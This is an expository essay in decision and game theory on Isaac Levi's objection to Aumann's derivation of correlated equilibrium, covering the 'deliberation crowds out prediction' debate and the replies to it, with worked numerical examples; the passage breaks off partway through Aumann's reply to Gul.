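# Isaac Levi's objection to Aumann's derivation of correlated equilibrium from Bayesian rationality

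## Aumann's theorem and where a player's own choice enters it

Game theory studies situations in which each person's outcome depends on several people's choices. Much of the subject consists of "solution concepts", rules that pick out, for any game, the combinations of choices that rational players might arrive at. The best known is Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann described a more general concept, correlated equilibrium, in which players may act on private information that is correlated with other players'. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), he proved that players who start from the same probabilities and always maximise expected utility play a correlated equilibrium.

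In *Prediction, Deliberation, and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997), the philosopher Isaac Levi objected that Aumann's proof gives players probabilities for their own choices, which someone who is still deciding should not have.

### The dispute over what a player should believe

Aumann's theorem belongs to a debate, already under way in 1982, about whether game theory and Bayesian decision theory are compatible. In Leonard Savage's 1954 version of Bayesian theory, a rational person has a probability for every uncertain matter that bears on his decision. He picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible results, each weighted by its probability.

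Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, applied this view to games and doubted the search for solution concepts. On their account, as Levi reports it, a player should form probabilities for the other players' moves and then maximise expected utility given those probabilities. No principle of Bayesian rationality specifies how he should form them. Whether his opponents are rational, and whether they think him rational, are empirical questions, and he should use whatever he knows about how such people behave. Players who do all this correctly may still reach an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium and satisfies no other solution concept. Kadane and Larkey had no objection to theorists studying what a player should do if he assumes that his opponents maximise expected utility, but they denied that rationality requires him to assume this. In a second paper,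 *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983), they complained that researchers on decision making often confuse claims about how people should decide with claims about how they do decide.

In a comment on *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, the game theorist John Harsanyi (1982) objected that this approach leaves out something the players know. He argued that solution concepts describe rational action among players who expect each other to act rationally, and that this expectation is information about the game.

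Aumann was closer to Kadane and Larkey than Harsanyi was. He too found Nash equilibrium hard to justify. In a two-person game, each player has reason to play their part of the equilibrium only if they expect the other to do the same, which looked circular to Aumann. He also agreed that players should have probabilities for each other's choices, but he did not accept that theory could not constrain those probabilities further. He thought Kadane and Larkey had overlooked that a rational player has to allow for how the others reason about his own play.

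### Correlated equilibrium in a game of chicken

A game here consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Aumann's main example is a version of chicken. Row chooses between top and bottom, Column chooses between left and right, and the first number in each box is Row's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
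| **Top** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Top and left are the cautious actions. If Row gives probability 0.9 to Column's playing left, his expected utility is 5.6 from top and 6.3 from bottom, so he plays bottom. If Column likewise gives probability 0.9 to Row's playing top, Column plays right, and both get 0. Each has maximised expected utility given his own beliefs, and on Kadane and Larkey's view neither has broken any rule of rationality.

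The game has three Nash equilibria. In (top, right), one player gets 2 and the other gets 7, and in (bottom, left) these payoffs are swapped. In the third, each player independently takes his cautious action with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 4⅔.

Forges and Ray (2024), in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*, explain correlated equilibrium with a mediator. Here the mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than (bottom, right), each with probability 1/3, and privately recommends to each player his own part of it. If Row hears "top", he knows that the mediator picked (top, left) or (top, right) with equal probability. Obeying is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 to him, while switching to bottom is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. If he hears "bottom", Column must have heard "left", so Row gets 7 by obeying and 6 by switching. Column's position mirrors Row's, so each does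 best to obey as long as the other does, and each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. No lottery over the three Nash equilibria could give them 5 each, since the two payoffs add up to 9 in two of those equilibria and 9⅓ in the third.

The mediator's distribution is a correlated equilibrium: a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that no player who learns only his own part gains by departing from it, given that the others keep to theirs. For two players the condition comes down to a list of linear inequalities. Write p(j, k) for the probability that Row's part is j and Column's is k, and h(j, k) for Row's payoff. Then for every action j of Row's and every alternative q,

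Σₖ p(j, k) · [h(j, k) − h(q, k)] ≥ 0,

and the same holds for Column with the roles exchanged. In chicken the sum for "top" is ⅓(6 − 7) + ⅓(2 − 0) = ⅓, and the sum for "bottom" is ⅓(7 − 6) = ⅓, so Row's conditions hold.

Many attractive schemes fail the test. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better to defect whatever the other does. Aumann imagines a coin toss that decides which player cooperates while the other defects. With his payoffs, each player expects 3 from this scheme, compared with 2 if both cooperate. But the player chosen to cooperate gets 0 by obeying and 1 by defecting, so the scheme is not a correlated equilibrium.

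### States, information and the common prior

The theorem involves no mediator. Aumann starts from a finite set of states of the world, each of which specifies everything that any player could be uncertain about, including every player's action. He then gives each player an information partition, which divides the states into cells. When a state obtains, the player learns only which cell contains it, and so cannot distinguish it from the other states in that cell.

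The chicken example needs three states. The letters below come from Forges and Ray's description of a device with three equally likely outputs, which they take from Aumann's 1974 paper.

| State | Prior | Row plays | Column plays | Row's cell | Column's cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | bottom | left | {A} | {A, B} |
| B | 1/3 | top | left | {B, C} | {A, B} |
| C | 1/3 | top | right | {B, C} | {C} |

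The "Prior" column gives the common prior, the single probability distribution from which every player starts. It covers all states of the world, including the players' own actions. When a player learns his cell, he conditions the prior on it to get his posterior. In state B, Row knows only that the state is B or C, so he gives probability 1/2 to left. Players' posteriors can differ only because the players have different information.

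Aumann describes the common prior as the one element of the model that does not follow from the Bayesian approach. He defends it by arguing that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational ground for holding different probabilities. Without a common prior, the theorem yields only a subjective correlated equilibrium, which satisfies the same condition except that the prior can differ between players. This weaker condition rules out very little. In one of Aumann's examples, a zero-sum game has a subjective correlated equilibrium in which both players expect to win 3.

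Two further conditions concern each player's own action. Aumann assumes that every player knows which action he takes. Formally, a player's action is the same at every state within any one of his cells. Row, for instance, plays top in both B and C. Aumann defines a player as Bayes rational at a state if the player's action there has at least as high an expected payoff, given his information, as any other action open to him.

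### The theorem and its proof

Aumann's main theorem is that if every player is Bayes rational at every state of the world, the distribution of the players' actions is a correlated equilibrium. He takes rationality at every state to be equivalent to common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone knows that all the players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The model has no state in which a player fails to maximise.

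He calls the result "embarrassingly easy to prove" once the set-up is in place, and the proof takes less than a dozen lines. It begins inside a single cell. Take a player i and one of his cells, P. Write s for the actions that the players in fact take, hᵢ for i's payoff, and E for expected value. Because i is Bayes rational, for any alternative action a,

E[hᵢ(s) | P] ≥ E[hᵢ(i plays a, the others as in s) | P].

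This inequality involves only i's posterior. For Row, it amounts to the two comparisons he made when there was a mediator: 4 against 3.5 in the cell {B, C}, and 7 against 6 in the cell {A}.

The definition of correlated equilibrium, however, concerns whole policies of departing from one's part, such as "play bottom whatever my part is". A policy like this assigns a replacement to each action the player might have taken. Since i takes the same action throughout P, the policy assigns the same replacement throughout P, so the inequality above covers that replacement.

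Aumann then multiplies the inequality for each cell by the cell's prior probability and adds up the results. The left side is now i's expected payoff, over all the states, from acting as he does, and the right side is his expected payoff from following the policy of departure. The left side is at least as large as the right, which is the condition for a correlated equilibrium.

Row's two cells have prior probabilities ⅔ and ⅓. He plays top in the first and bottom in the second, which gives him an expected utility of ⅔ · 4 + ⅓ · 7 = 5. Always playing top would give him ⅔ · 4 + ⅓ · 6 = 4⅔, always playing bottom ⅔ · 3.5 + ⅓ · 7 = 4⅔, and doing the opposite in each cell ⅔ · 3.5 + ⅓ · 6 = 4⅓.

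Each player's inequality uses only that player's prior. If the players share a prior, all their inequalities hold for the same distribution, which is therefore a correlated equilibrium. In chicken with separate priors, both players could be confident enough to play boldly in every state, as in the collision described earlier. With a common prior, Row's condition for playing bottom requires (bottom, left) to be at least twice as probable as (bottom, right), and Column's condition for playing right requires (top, right) to be at least twice as probable as (bottom, right). The collision, (bottom, right), can therefore have a probability of at most 1/5.

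The converse also holds. Given any correlated equilibrium, let the states be the combinations of actions, let the equilibrium distribution be the prior, and let each player learn only his own action. Every player is then Bayes rational at every state with positive probability.

### The player's probabilities for his own action

In this model a player has a probability for his own action at two points, and Levi objects to both. The first is before any information arrives. Row and Column share a common prior that puts 2/3 on the states in which Row plays top, so Row starts out with a probability of 2/3 that he himself will play top. Aumann uses the same 2/3 in his proof as the weight on the cell {B, C} when he adds up the inequalities.

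Row also has a posterior probability for playing top, which he forms once he has learned his cell. If the cell is {B, C}, he plays top in every state he still considers possible, so his posterior for top is 1. If the cell is {A}, his posterior for top is 0. This certainty follows from the assumption that each player knows his own action. The proof relies on the same assumption when it treats the replacement action as fixed within a cell.

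Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, points out that Savage's states leave out the decision-maker's own choice, whereas Aumann's include the choices of all the players. Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, describes a player's own strategy as a control variable, which the player sets, and the other players' strategies as state variables, which the player must take as given. If we applied that division strictly to a game, Row's states would describe what Column does and Column's states would describe what Row does, so the two players would have no common set of states over which to share a prior.

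Aumann removes the division, which he calls the "chief innovation" of his model. He treats a player's knowledge of his own action like any other private information. Because each state specifies every player's action, a single prior and the partitions determine what each player believes about the others and about their beliefs. Suppose that Row is in the cell {B, C}. He thinks it equally likely that Column is in {A, B}, unsure whether Row will play top or bottom, and that Column is in {C}, certain that Row will play top. Row therefore has a definite view of what Column expects him to do, which Aumann found missing in Kadane and Larkey.

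The correlation in correlated equilibrium depends on this treatment too. According to *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016), correlated equilibrium differs from Nash equilibrium in the form of the prior. Under Nash equilibrium the prior is a product of separate distributions, one for each player, so a player's beliefs about the others are the same whatever he does. Under correlated equilibrium those beliefs can vary with his own action. Row's probability for left, for example, is 1/2 when he plays top and 1 when he plays bottom.

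Aumann also used the theorem to reinterpret randomised strategies. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the usual advice is to choose heads or tails at random. Aumann's players do not randomise, since each knows which side he will show, and the probability of 1/2 describes his opponent's ignorance of that choice. Aumann expected readers to find it odd that a player's choice is part of the state of the world, and he defended including it there as the point of view of an outside observer.

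## Levi's argument that a deliberating agent should not predict his choice

Levi thinks that an agent who is deciding whether to do something cannot also predict his choice. His slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". He argued for it in papers from 1989 and 1991, which he reprinted in *The Covenant of Reason* (1997), which also contains his objection to Aumann. Wolfgang Spohn had defended a similar view in 1977. Rabinowicz (2002) rejected both men's arguments in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, and Levi (2007) replied in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

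### The weak and strong theses

Rabinowicz separates two claims. The weak thesis is that an agent does not give a probability of 0 or 1 to any of the options he is choosing among. The strong thesis is that he gives them no probabilities at all. In Aumann's model, once Row has his information, he is certain that he will play top, which conflicts with both theses. His initial probability of 2/3 conflicts only with the strong thesis.

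Levi accepted the strong thesis almost as Rabinowicz worded it, but he thought the weak thesis needed revising. An agent can be certain that he will take one or another of his options, and this is already a prediction with probability 1. He can also assign probability 0 to something without ruling it out. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will settle at one half with probability 1, but it is still possible that it won't.

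Levi's own weak thesis is that the agent must regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning that it is consistent with everything he fully believes. Rabinowicz's version implies Levi's, because an option the agent had ruled out would have probability 0. The reverse does not hold, since an option could have probability 0 and still be a serious possibility.

The weak thesis reflects Levi's view that once an agent is certain he will not do B, B is no longer an option for him, even if he believes that doing B is within his power. Rabinowicz calls this view controversial but grants it for the sake of argument. Alan Hájek disputes it in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), pointing out that someone who is certain that he will order the red wine is still able to order the white.

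Both theses apply only to the options that the agent is choosing among now. Levi lets him predict his own future choices in the same way as other people's choices. On Monday he may think it 70 per cent likely that he will order fish on Friday, but when he is choosing his meal on Friday, he should assign no probability to ordering fish.

The strong thesis also permits conditional probabilities, such as the probability of indigestion if he orders the fish. But it reaches beyond the options themselves to any event whose probability depends on which option the agent takes. If E is such an event and A is an option, the probability calculus gives

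P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)].

An agent who had all three probabilities on the right would therefore also have a probability for A. Hájek considers this a serious drawback. In his example, a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. While he deliberates, the strong thesis does not allow him to assign any probability to her worrying.

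### Levi's betting argument

Bayesians often measure a person's probability for an event by his betting rate. This is the price at which he would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on the event, divided by the bet's stake. If that price is 3.50 for a bet that pays 5 when it rains, his probability for rain is 0.7. Levi applied the same method to an agent's own options.

Suppose an agent must choose between A, which is worth 10 to him, and B, which is worth 6. Someone offers him a bet that costs 5 and pays 5 if he does A. He decides on the bet and the act together, so he has four options.

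| | Does A | Does B |
|---|---|---|
| **Buys the bet** | 10 + 5 − 5 = 10 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| **Declines the bet** | 10 | 6 |

If he buys the bet and does A, he gets 10, and nothing else would give him more. If the bet cost 6, he could get at most 9 by buying it, so he would decline. He will therefore pay at most 5, the full stake. Levi takes the betting rate from this highest price, so the agent's rate for A is 1.

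If betting rates are probabilities, the agent is certain that he will do A. Levi takes this to be absolute certainty because the price is exactly the full stake. B is then no longer a serious possibility, so by the weak thesis it is not an option. The same reasoning applies to larger sets of options. If A and B are both worth 10 and C is worth 6, the agent will pay the full stake for a bet that he will do either A or B, so C is no longer an option.

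Levi distinguishes an agent's available options, which he can choose, from his admissible options, which the standard of rational choice permits. If the argument is right, the two sets always coincide for an agent who has probabilities for his options, because he has already ruled out any option the standard would exclude. Levi sees no contradiction in this, but he thinks a standard of choice is useful only if it sometimes excludes an available option. He therefore rejects the argument's assumption that the agent has probabilities for A and B.

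Levi's agent expects to choose well. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) observes that philosophers have focused on people who expect to choose badly, such as Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he will not write a review he has strong reason to write. She instead considers the "happy cases", in which a person predicts that he will do what he has strong reason to do.

### Objections to the betting argument

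Rabinowicz objected that Levi's argument shows only that the agent is willing to buy the bet and do A, not that he is willing to buy the bet considered on its own. If the agent thinks there is one chance in ten that he will buy the bet and then do B, the bet has an expected loss of 0.5, and he should refuse it at that price. Rabinowicz compares him to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. The motorist is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will change lanes, he should not accelerate.

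Levi replied that his example leaves no room for such doubts. "Buy the bet and do A" is one of the agent's options, and an agent who has an option is sure that he will carry it out if he chooses it. The agent could consider the bet on its own only if he were not deciding between A and B. In that case Levi allows him to assign probabilities to A and B, because he is not deliberating.

Levi is right about what the agent should do when he faces the four options. But the agent will pay the full stake because he can make sure of winning, so his willingness to pay it is poor evidence of how confident he was, before anyone offered him a bet, that he would do A.

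Rabinowicz also argued that Levi's reasoning gives incoherent probabilities when options tie. Suppose that A and B are both worth 10. The agent could pay the full stake for a bet on A, do A, and lose nothing. He could do the same with B. By Levi's method, each option would then have probability 1.

Levi agreed that this would be absurd, but denied that his argument leads to it. He said that no rational agent would pay the full stake for both bets, and that a tie between the options does not determine the price of either bet, only that a bet on "A or B" is worth its full stake. This does not fully answer the objection, because Rabinowicz had let the agent take one bet or the other, never both. Levi does not explain why the highest price the agent would pay for a single bet reveals his probability when A is worth 10 and B is worth 6, but not when both are worth 10.

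Hájek attacks a different step. He argues that an agent who is certain he will choose rationally may not yet know which choice is rational, so the worse options remain serious possibilities for him while he finds out. Levi might answer that an ideally rational agent sees at once which option is best. Hájek replies that such an agent has nothing to deliberate about, and that the slogan should then be "rationality crowds out deliberation".

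I think this is the strongest objection to the argument as an account of deliberation. The calculation above assumed that the agent already knew A was worth 10 and B was worth 6. Someone still comparing two job offers has no such figures, so he has no reason to pay the full stake for a bet on either. Hájek adds that, in any case, a rational agent should not be certain that he will choose rationally, since his evidence about himself will rarely rule out a lapse.

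### Whether bets can measure an agent's probability for his own choice

Levi considers only buying the bet. With a stake of 5, the agent in his example would also sell the bet at any price above 4, because he could then keep the price, do B and end up with more than 10. His buying and selling prices both equal the full stake only if the stake is no more than 4, the difference in value between A and B. Levi thought it unclear whether a deliberating agent always has a betting rate for his options.

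Spohn's first argument was that he has none. An agent's willingness to bet on his own act, Spohn held, depends only on what he would gain by winning. Rabinowicz illustrates this with an agent for whom A is worth 4 less than B:

- A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 offers a net gain of 5. This is enough to make A the better option, so the agent buys the bet and does A.
- A bet on A that costs 4 and pays 6 offers a net gain of 2. B remains better, so the agent declines the bet and does B.

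The price of each bet is two thirds of its stake. If the agent's probability for A determined how he bet, he would buy both when it was above 2/3 and neither when it was below. But he buys one and declines the other, so his behaviour does not correspond to any probability for A.

Rabinowicz noticed that this argument assumes the agent is certain to do A once he has bet on it. Spohn would have to assume that the agent is sure of his own rationality, an assumption that conflicts with the weak thesis. Rabinowicz therefore built a version that does not need this assumption. An offer to bet on A gives the agent a new reason to do A, and so makes it more likely that he will. Because the offer changes the probability of A, the bet cannot measure that probability.

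This version risked ruling out predictions of future choices as well, since a bet on what I will do next week also gives me a reason to do it. Rabinowicz avoided this by imagining that the agent forgets the bet as soon as he makes it, so that it has no effect on next week's choice. But if the agent chooses the act and the bet at the same moment, he has no time to forget the bet.

Rabinowicz concluded that if probabilities are just betting rates, a deliberating agent has none for his present options. He preferred to reject the premise that probabilities are betting rates. In his view, a probability measures the strength of a belief, and a bet can be used to measure it only if the bet doesn't change the belief. Hájek agrees, and gives the example that he is confident he will fall asleep tonight, but would probably lie awake if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep.

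Rabinowicz also described an arrangement that might reveal an agent's probability for his own act without disturbing it. The agent commits himself to a price for a bet on A, and another party then decides whether he must buy the bet or sell it. As long as he has no idea which it will be, the commitment gives him no new reason to do A or avoid it. Suppose his probability for A is 0.7 and the stake is 10. At a price of 7 he expects to break even whether he buys or sells. At any other price he expects to lose on one side, so a cautious agent, who judges each option by its worst expected result, would accept only 7. Rabinowicz admitted that such complete uncertainty is very rare, and that the method is unlikely to work in practice.

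Levi's 2007 reply changed what was at issue. He said he had always meant his argument to depend on the assumption that probabilities are betting rates, though he had not stated this in the earlier papers and did not blame Rabinowicz for missing it. He also denied ever claiming that an agent who assigns probabilities to his own options is incoherent. In his view, such an agent can be perfectly coherent, but those probabilities are "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", and the agent must not use them to calculate expected values.

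After this clarification, Levi and Rabinowicz disagree less than a reader would expect from the titles of their papers. Both accept that the bets a deliberating agent would make on what he will choose do not show how likely he thinks each choice is. Levi holds that a probability has lost its function if it cannot be used to calculate expected values, while Rabinowicz still counts it as a degree of belief.

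### Whether self-probabilities have any use

Spohn's second argument, which does not mention bets, is that an agent comparing his options does not need the probability that he will choose each one. He chooses the option he likes most, and how much he likes it depends on what he expects to result from it. When Row compared 5.6 for top with 6.3 for bottom in the game of chicken, he used his probability of 0.9 that Column would play left, but he did not need a probability that he himself would play top.

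Rabinowicz asks why an agent should give up his self-probabilities, even if they are useless. Before deliberating, the agent may have had good evidence about what he would do, and he still has that evidence, which starting to deliberate has not undermined. Hájek makes the same point by arguing that the strong thesis conflicts with Bayesian theory, in which people revise their probabilities only by taking in new evidence. Under the strong thesis, an agent's probabilities for his options vanish when he starts to deliberate and return when he stops.

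Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. They imagine Miss Marple, who was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler was the murderer. At lunch she learned something new, and she is still working out what it means. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75 per cent confident, but she has not yet reached a new figure. Liu and Price suggest that a deliberating agent is likewise between opinions. The comparison is imperfect, because Marple has new evidence to absorb and the agent may have none.

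Their fuller explanation concerns how people know their own minds. If someone asks me whether I believe it is raining, I think about the weather, not about my beliefs. In the same way, they argue, if someone asks me what I am going to do while I am still deciding, I can answer only by considering what I have reason to do, although an onlooker can treat the question as one about evidence.

Rabinowicz thought that self-probabilities could also be useful, because an agent who thinks it very unlikely that he will take some unattractive option can spend less time considering it. He reports that Spohn replied in private correspondence that this treats decision theory as a theory of the process of deliberating. Spohn considered decision theory entirely unsuited to that purpose.

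James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, gave self-probabilities a much larger role in a 2002 paper on Levi. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) explains his argument. Joyce agreed with Levi that an agent's probability of doing A is no reason for or against doing it. But he thought that an agent's beliefs about his own decisions are self-fulfilling. As A comes to look better, the agent grows more confident that he will decide on A. This confidence makes the decision more likely, and so provides evidence for itself. When he becomes certain, he has decided. Joyce therefore held that deliberation consists partly in predicting one's own decision, and he wrote that it "mandates" prediction.

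Liu and Price consider this dispute largely verbal. Joyce describes a growing belief about one's decision, and others would call the same thing a growing intention. Joyce also held that a deliberating agent may ignore his evidence about what he is likely to do, and this idea is much of what attracts people to Levi's view. I find Liu and Price's view persuasive for ordinary decisions, where both sides would have the agent weigh the same considerations and reach the same choice.

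Cases are harder when an agent's choice is evidence about the circumstances that determine its results. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, analyses one that Andy Egan devised. You can shoot a tyrant or refrain. Shooting is worth 10 if you hit him and −10 if you miss, and refraining is worth 0. Thirty per cent of people like you have a brain lesion that would make them miss, and the rest would hit. Seventy per cent of those with the lesion have the nerve to shoot, compared with only 10 per cent of those without it.

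If the probability of the lesion is 0.3, shooting has an expected value of 0.7 · 10 − 0.3 · 10 = 4, so it looks better than refraining. But an inclination to shoot is evidence that you have the lesion. Given that you shoot, the probability of the lesion is 0.75, and the expected value of shooting falls to −5. If you then lean towards refraining, the lesion becomes less likely and shooting looks attractive again.

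Joyce argues that you should not act until your opinions have settled. On the version of the calculation he favours, they settle when your probability for the lesion is 0.5 and your probability of shooting is 0.4. Shooting and refraining are then both worth 0, and you may rationally do either. Here your probability for your own act affects how you evaluate your options, because it affects how likely you think you are to miss.

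Levi would not accept the case as Joyce describes it. He discusses a similar case, Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has arranged the agent's rewards according to a forecast of his choice. Causal decision theory, which Joyce defends, evaluates an act only by what it would bring about. Standard expected utility theory can give a different recommendation only if the agent has a probability for each forecast given his choice. The problem specifies only the reverse, the probability of each choice given the forecast. Levi argues that the agent can derive the first from the second only if he also has an unconditional probability for each forecast, and that he would then have probabilities for his own choice. Levi concludes that this is not a proper decision problem.

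The same reasoning applies to the lesion. Its probability is 0.75 if you shoot and 0.125 if you refrain, so by the formula given earlier, an overall probability of 0.3 implies that you will shoot with probability (0.3 − 0.125) / (0.75 − 0.125) = 0.28. To avoid assigning that probability to shooting while you deliberate, you would have to give up the 0.3 as well, even though you know that 30 per cent of people like you have the lesion.

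## What the objection removes from the theorem, and the replies

Levi used both theses against Aumann in *Prediction, deliberation, and correlated equilibrium*. Rabinowicz reports that Levi argued that the common prior conflicts with the strong thesis, because the prior gives each player a probability for each of his own options.

Levi also argued that common knowledge of rationality conflicts with the weak thesis. If everyone knows that all the players are rational, each player knows that he himself is rational. In the game of chicken, once Row has worked out that top is his better action in the cell {B, C}, he can conclude that he will play it. By the weak thesis, he then has nothing left to decide.

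Rabinowicz thought game theorists could avoid this conflict by not requiring a player to believe in his own rationality. But he said he did not know whether results that depend on the common prior could still hold under the strong thesis.

Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* (1997), make a point about the prisoner's dilemma that also applies to Row. A theorist may assume that players are rational and work out what they will do, but a player who considers departing from the predicted action cannot go on assuming that he will act as predicted. Levi could agree, since if Row sets an assumption aside while he deliberates, he does not fully believe it then. In Aumann's model, however, Row never sets the assumption aside, since he is certain of his action in every cell.

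### Changing a player's prior in chicken

To see how much the theorem depends on Row's probability for his own action, let his prior probability for top be any number t between 0 and 1. As before, he believes that left and right are equally likely if he plays top, and that left is certain if he plays bottom. Row's prior is then as follows.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | t/2 | t/2 |
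| **Bottom** | 1 − t | 0 |

Row's choices stay optimal. He still compares 4 with 3.5 when he plays top and 7 with 6 when he plays bottom. Neither comparison depends on t, so he could make both without assigning t a value. But Column's prior still gives 1/3 to each of the three outcomes, so unless t is 2/3, the players no longer have a common prior. Aumann's theorem then guarantees only a subjective correlated equilibrium, although neither player has changed what he does or what he expects of the other.

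The original distribution, with 1/3 on each outcome, still gives the right posteriors for both players, and Aumann's proof works for it. The weights in the proof must come from the same distribution for every player, but nobody has to believe that distribution.

Row's probability for top does matter if Column holds it. Suppose Column adopted Row's prior with t = 0.9. When Column was about to play left, he would give top a probability of 0.45/0.55, or 9/11. His expected payoff would then be about 5.73 from right and 5.27 from left, so he would switch to right.

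The strong thesis therefore lets each player have the beliefs about the other that the equilibrium requires. It does not let Row adopt Column's beliefs as well. Rabinowicz shows that four conditional probabilities, two in each direction, can fix the unconditional ones. Here, Row's probability for left is 1/2 given top and 1 given bottom, while Column's probability for top is 1/2 given left and 1 given right. If Row accepted all four, he would have

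P(top) = 1 − P(left)/2 and P(left) = 1 − P(top)/2,

and the only solution gives top a probability of 2/3. Row can avoid this by treating two of the four as facts about what Column believes, without believing them himself. A common prior does not allow him to do that.

### Posteriors that fit no single distribution

The players' posteriors are consistent with each other in chicken, even when their priors differ, but not in the zero-sum game that Aumann uses to show how little a subjective correlated equilibrium rules out. The table gives Row's payoffs, and Column loses whatever Row wins.

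| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Row can guarantee at least 1 by playing top, and Column can guarantee losing no more than 1 by playing left. Aumann finds the argument for playing this way extremely compelling, and (top, left) is the game's only correlated equilibrium. But suppose the players have these priors, with probability 0 on every other outcome.

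| | Row's prior | Column's prior |
|---|---|---|
| **Middle, centre** | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| **Middle, right** | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| **Bottom, centre** | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| **Bottom, right** | 1/3 | 1/6 |

When Row plays middle, he thinks Column is twice as likely to play centre as right. He expects (2/3) · 9 − (1/3) · 9 = 3, compared with 2 from top and −3 from bottom. When Column plays centre, he thinks Row is twice as likely to play bottom as middle, and he also expects 3, compared with 2 from left. The same figures hold when Row plays bottom and when Column plays right. Both players maximise expected utility in every state, and each expects to win 3 from the other.

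Adjusting the players' probabilities for their own actions cannot remove this disagreement. Whatever probability Row gives to middle, he will still think centre twice as likely as right when he plays it. Suppose that a single distribution p did yield both players' posteriors. Write M and B for middle and bottom, and C and R for centre and right. Row's posteriors require p(M, C) = 2p(M, R) and p(B, R) = 2p(B, C). Column's require p(M, R) = 2p(B, R) and p(B, C) = 2p(M, C). Together these give

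p(M, C) = 2p(M, R) = 4p(B, R) = 8p(B, C) = 16p(M, C).

All four probabilities would have to be 0, yet these are the only outcomes that either player thinks possible.

The theorem requires a joint distribution that yields every player's posteriors. Levi's objection rules out the simplest explanation of why there would be one, which is that each player holds it while he decides, but it does not show that no such distribution exists. If the posteriors need not come from one joint distribution, the theorem establishes very little. Aumann notes that almost any two-person game has a subjective correlated equilibrium in which each player expects nearly the highest payoff the game offers him. The exceptions are games with a weakly dominated action, meaning one for which some other action never does worse and sometimes does better.

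It is hard to see why rational players' posteriors should fit a distribution that none of them holds. Hédoin accepts that evidence may lead people to agree about a lottery or a recurring natural event. A game is different, because what Ann should expect of Bob depends on what Bob believes, including what he believes about her. A rule for choosing the right prior would help Ann only if she thought Bob followed it too, and Bayesian theory does not require her to think so.

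The players might not even be able to detect that their posteriors fail to fit a common prior. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, considers what a player believes, what he believes the others believe, and so on up to any finite level. He proves that in finite models a common prior restricts these beliefs only by requiring the players to agree on which states have positive probability. Row and Column already agree on that in the zero-sum game, so however many levels an investigator examined, some model with a common prior would match their beliefs at all of those levels.

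### Aumann's outside observer

Aumann answered part of the objection in 1987, ten years before Levi's chapter appeared. He admitted that his model seems to force each player to take whatever action the state specifies. He replied that the model describes the game as seen by an outside observer, who does not know what the players will choose.

Aumann thought that the players must also take this point of view. In the cell {B, C}, Row knows the state is not A, but he has to keep A in the model because Column may be unable to rule it out.

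Aumann also asked how a player's own choice could help him guess what the others will do. He answered that "the player is not really conditioning on his choice" but on the information that leads him to make it. In the version of chicken with a mediator, Row learns about Column's instruction from hearing "top", and he learns nothing more from his own decision to obey.

This reply deals well with the worry that Row treats his own choice as evidence about Column's, but it does not explain why Row should have a probability for his own action. Keeping state A in the model requires Row to consider how likely Column thinks A is, but Row needs no opinion about whether he will play bottom. If only the observer holds the prior, nothing ensures that the players' posteriors come from it, and in the zero-sum game no observer could hold a prior that yields them. Aumann's theorem assumes that each player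 has a distribution over all the states.

Aumann has another reply, because Levi allows people to predict their future choices. If Row and Column formed their prior before receiving any information, each could give probability 2/3 to Row's later playing top without violating the strong thesis. When the time came to choose, Row would have to drop his opinion about his own action, but he could keep his posterior for Column's, which is what the proof requires. This reply assumes that the players shared a prior at some earlier time.

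### Whether the players ever held the prior

In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), the economist Faruk Gul asked whether the prior describes such a time. He considered two interpretations of Aumann's model and argued that neither supports Aumann's conclusion.

In one interpretation, the players actually held the prior at an earlier stage. Gul considered this interpretation "distinctively non-Bayesian", and he found both the common prior and the players' beliefs about their own actions problematic. His complaint about those beliefs resembles Levi's, but Hédoin connects it to the older problem of what it means for a player to randomise, not to deliberation.

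In the other interpretation, there was no earlier stage. The players have only their present beliefs about one another's actions and beliefs, and the prior is a way of writing these down. Gul argued that the common prior assumption and Aumann's conclusion then have no meaning. This is too strong, because the assumption can still mean that some single distribution yields all the players' posteriors, which is true in chicken and false in the zero-sum game. But this interpretation gives no reason to expect rational players to have such posteriors.

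Aumann replied in the same issue of *Econometrica*. According to Hédoin, he held that the prior stage can be hypothetical, since axiomatic arguments often rely on situations that never existed. He also gave a proof that players have a common prior if they satisfy two conditions:

- Players with the same information have the same probabilities.
- A player who learns something new updates his probabilities by conditioning on it.

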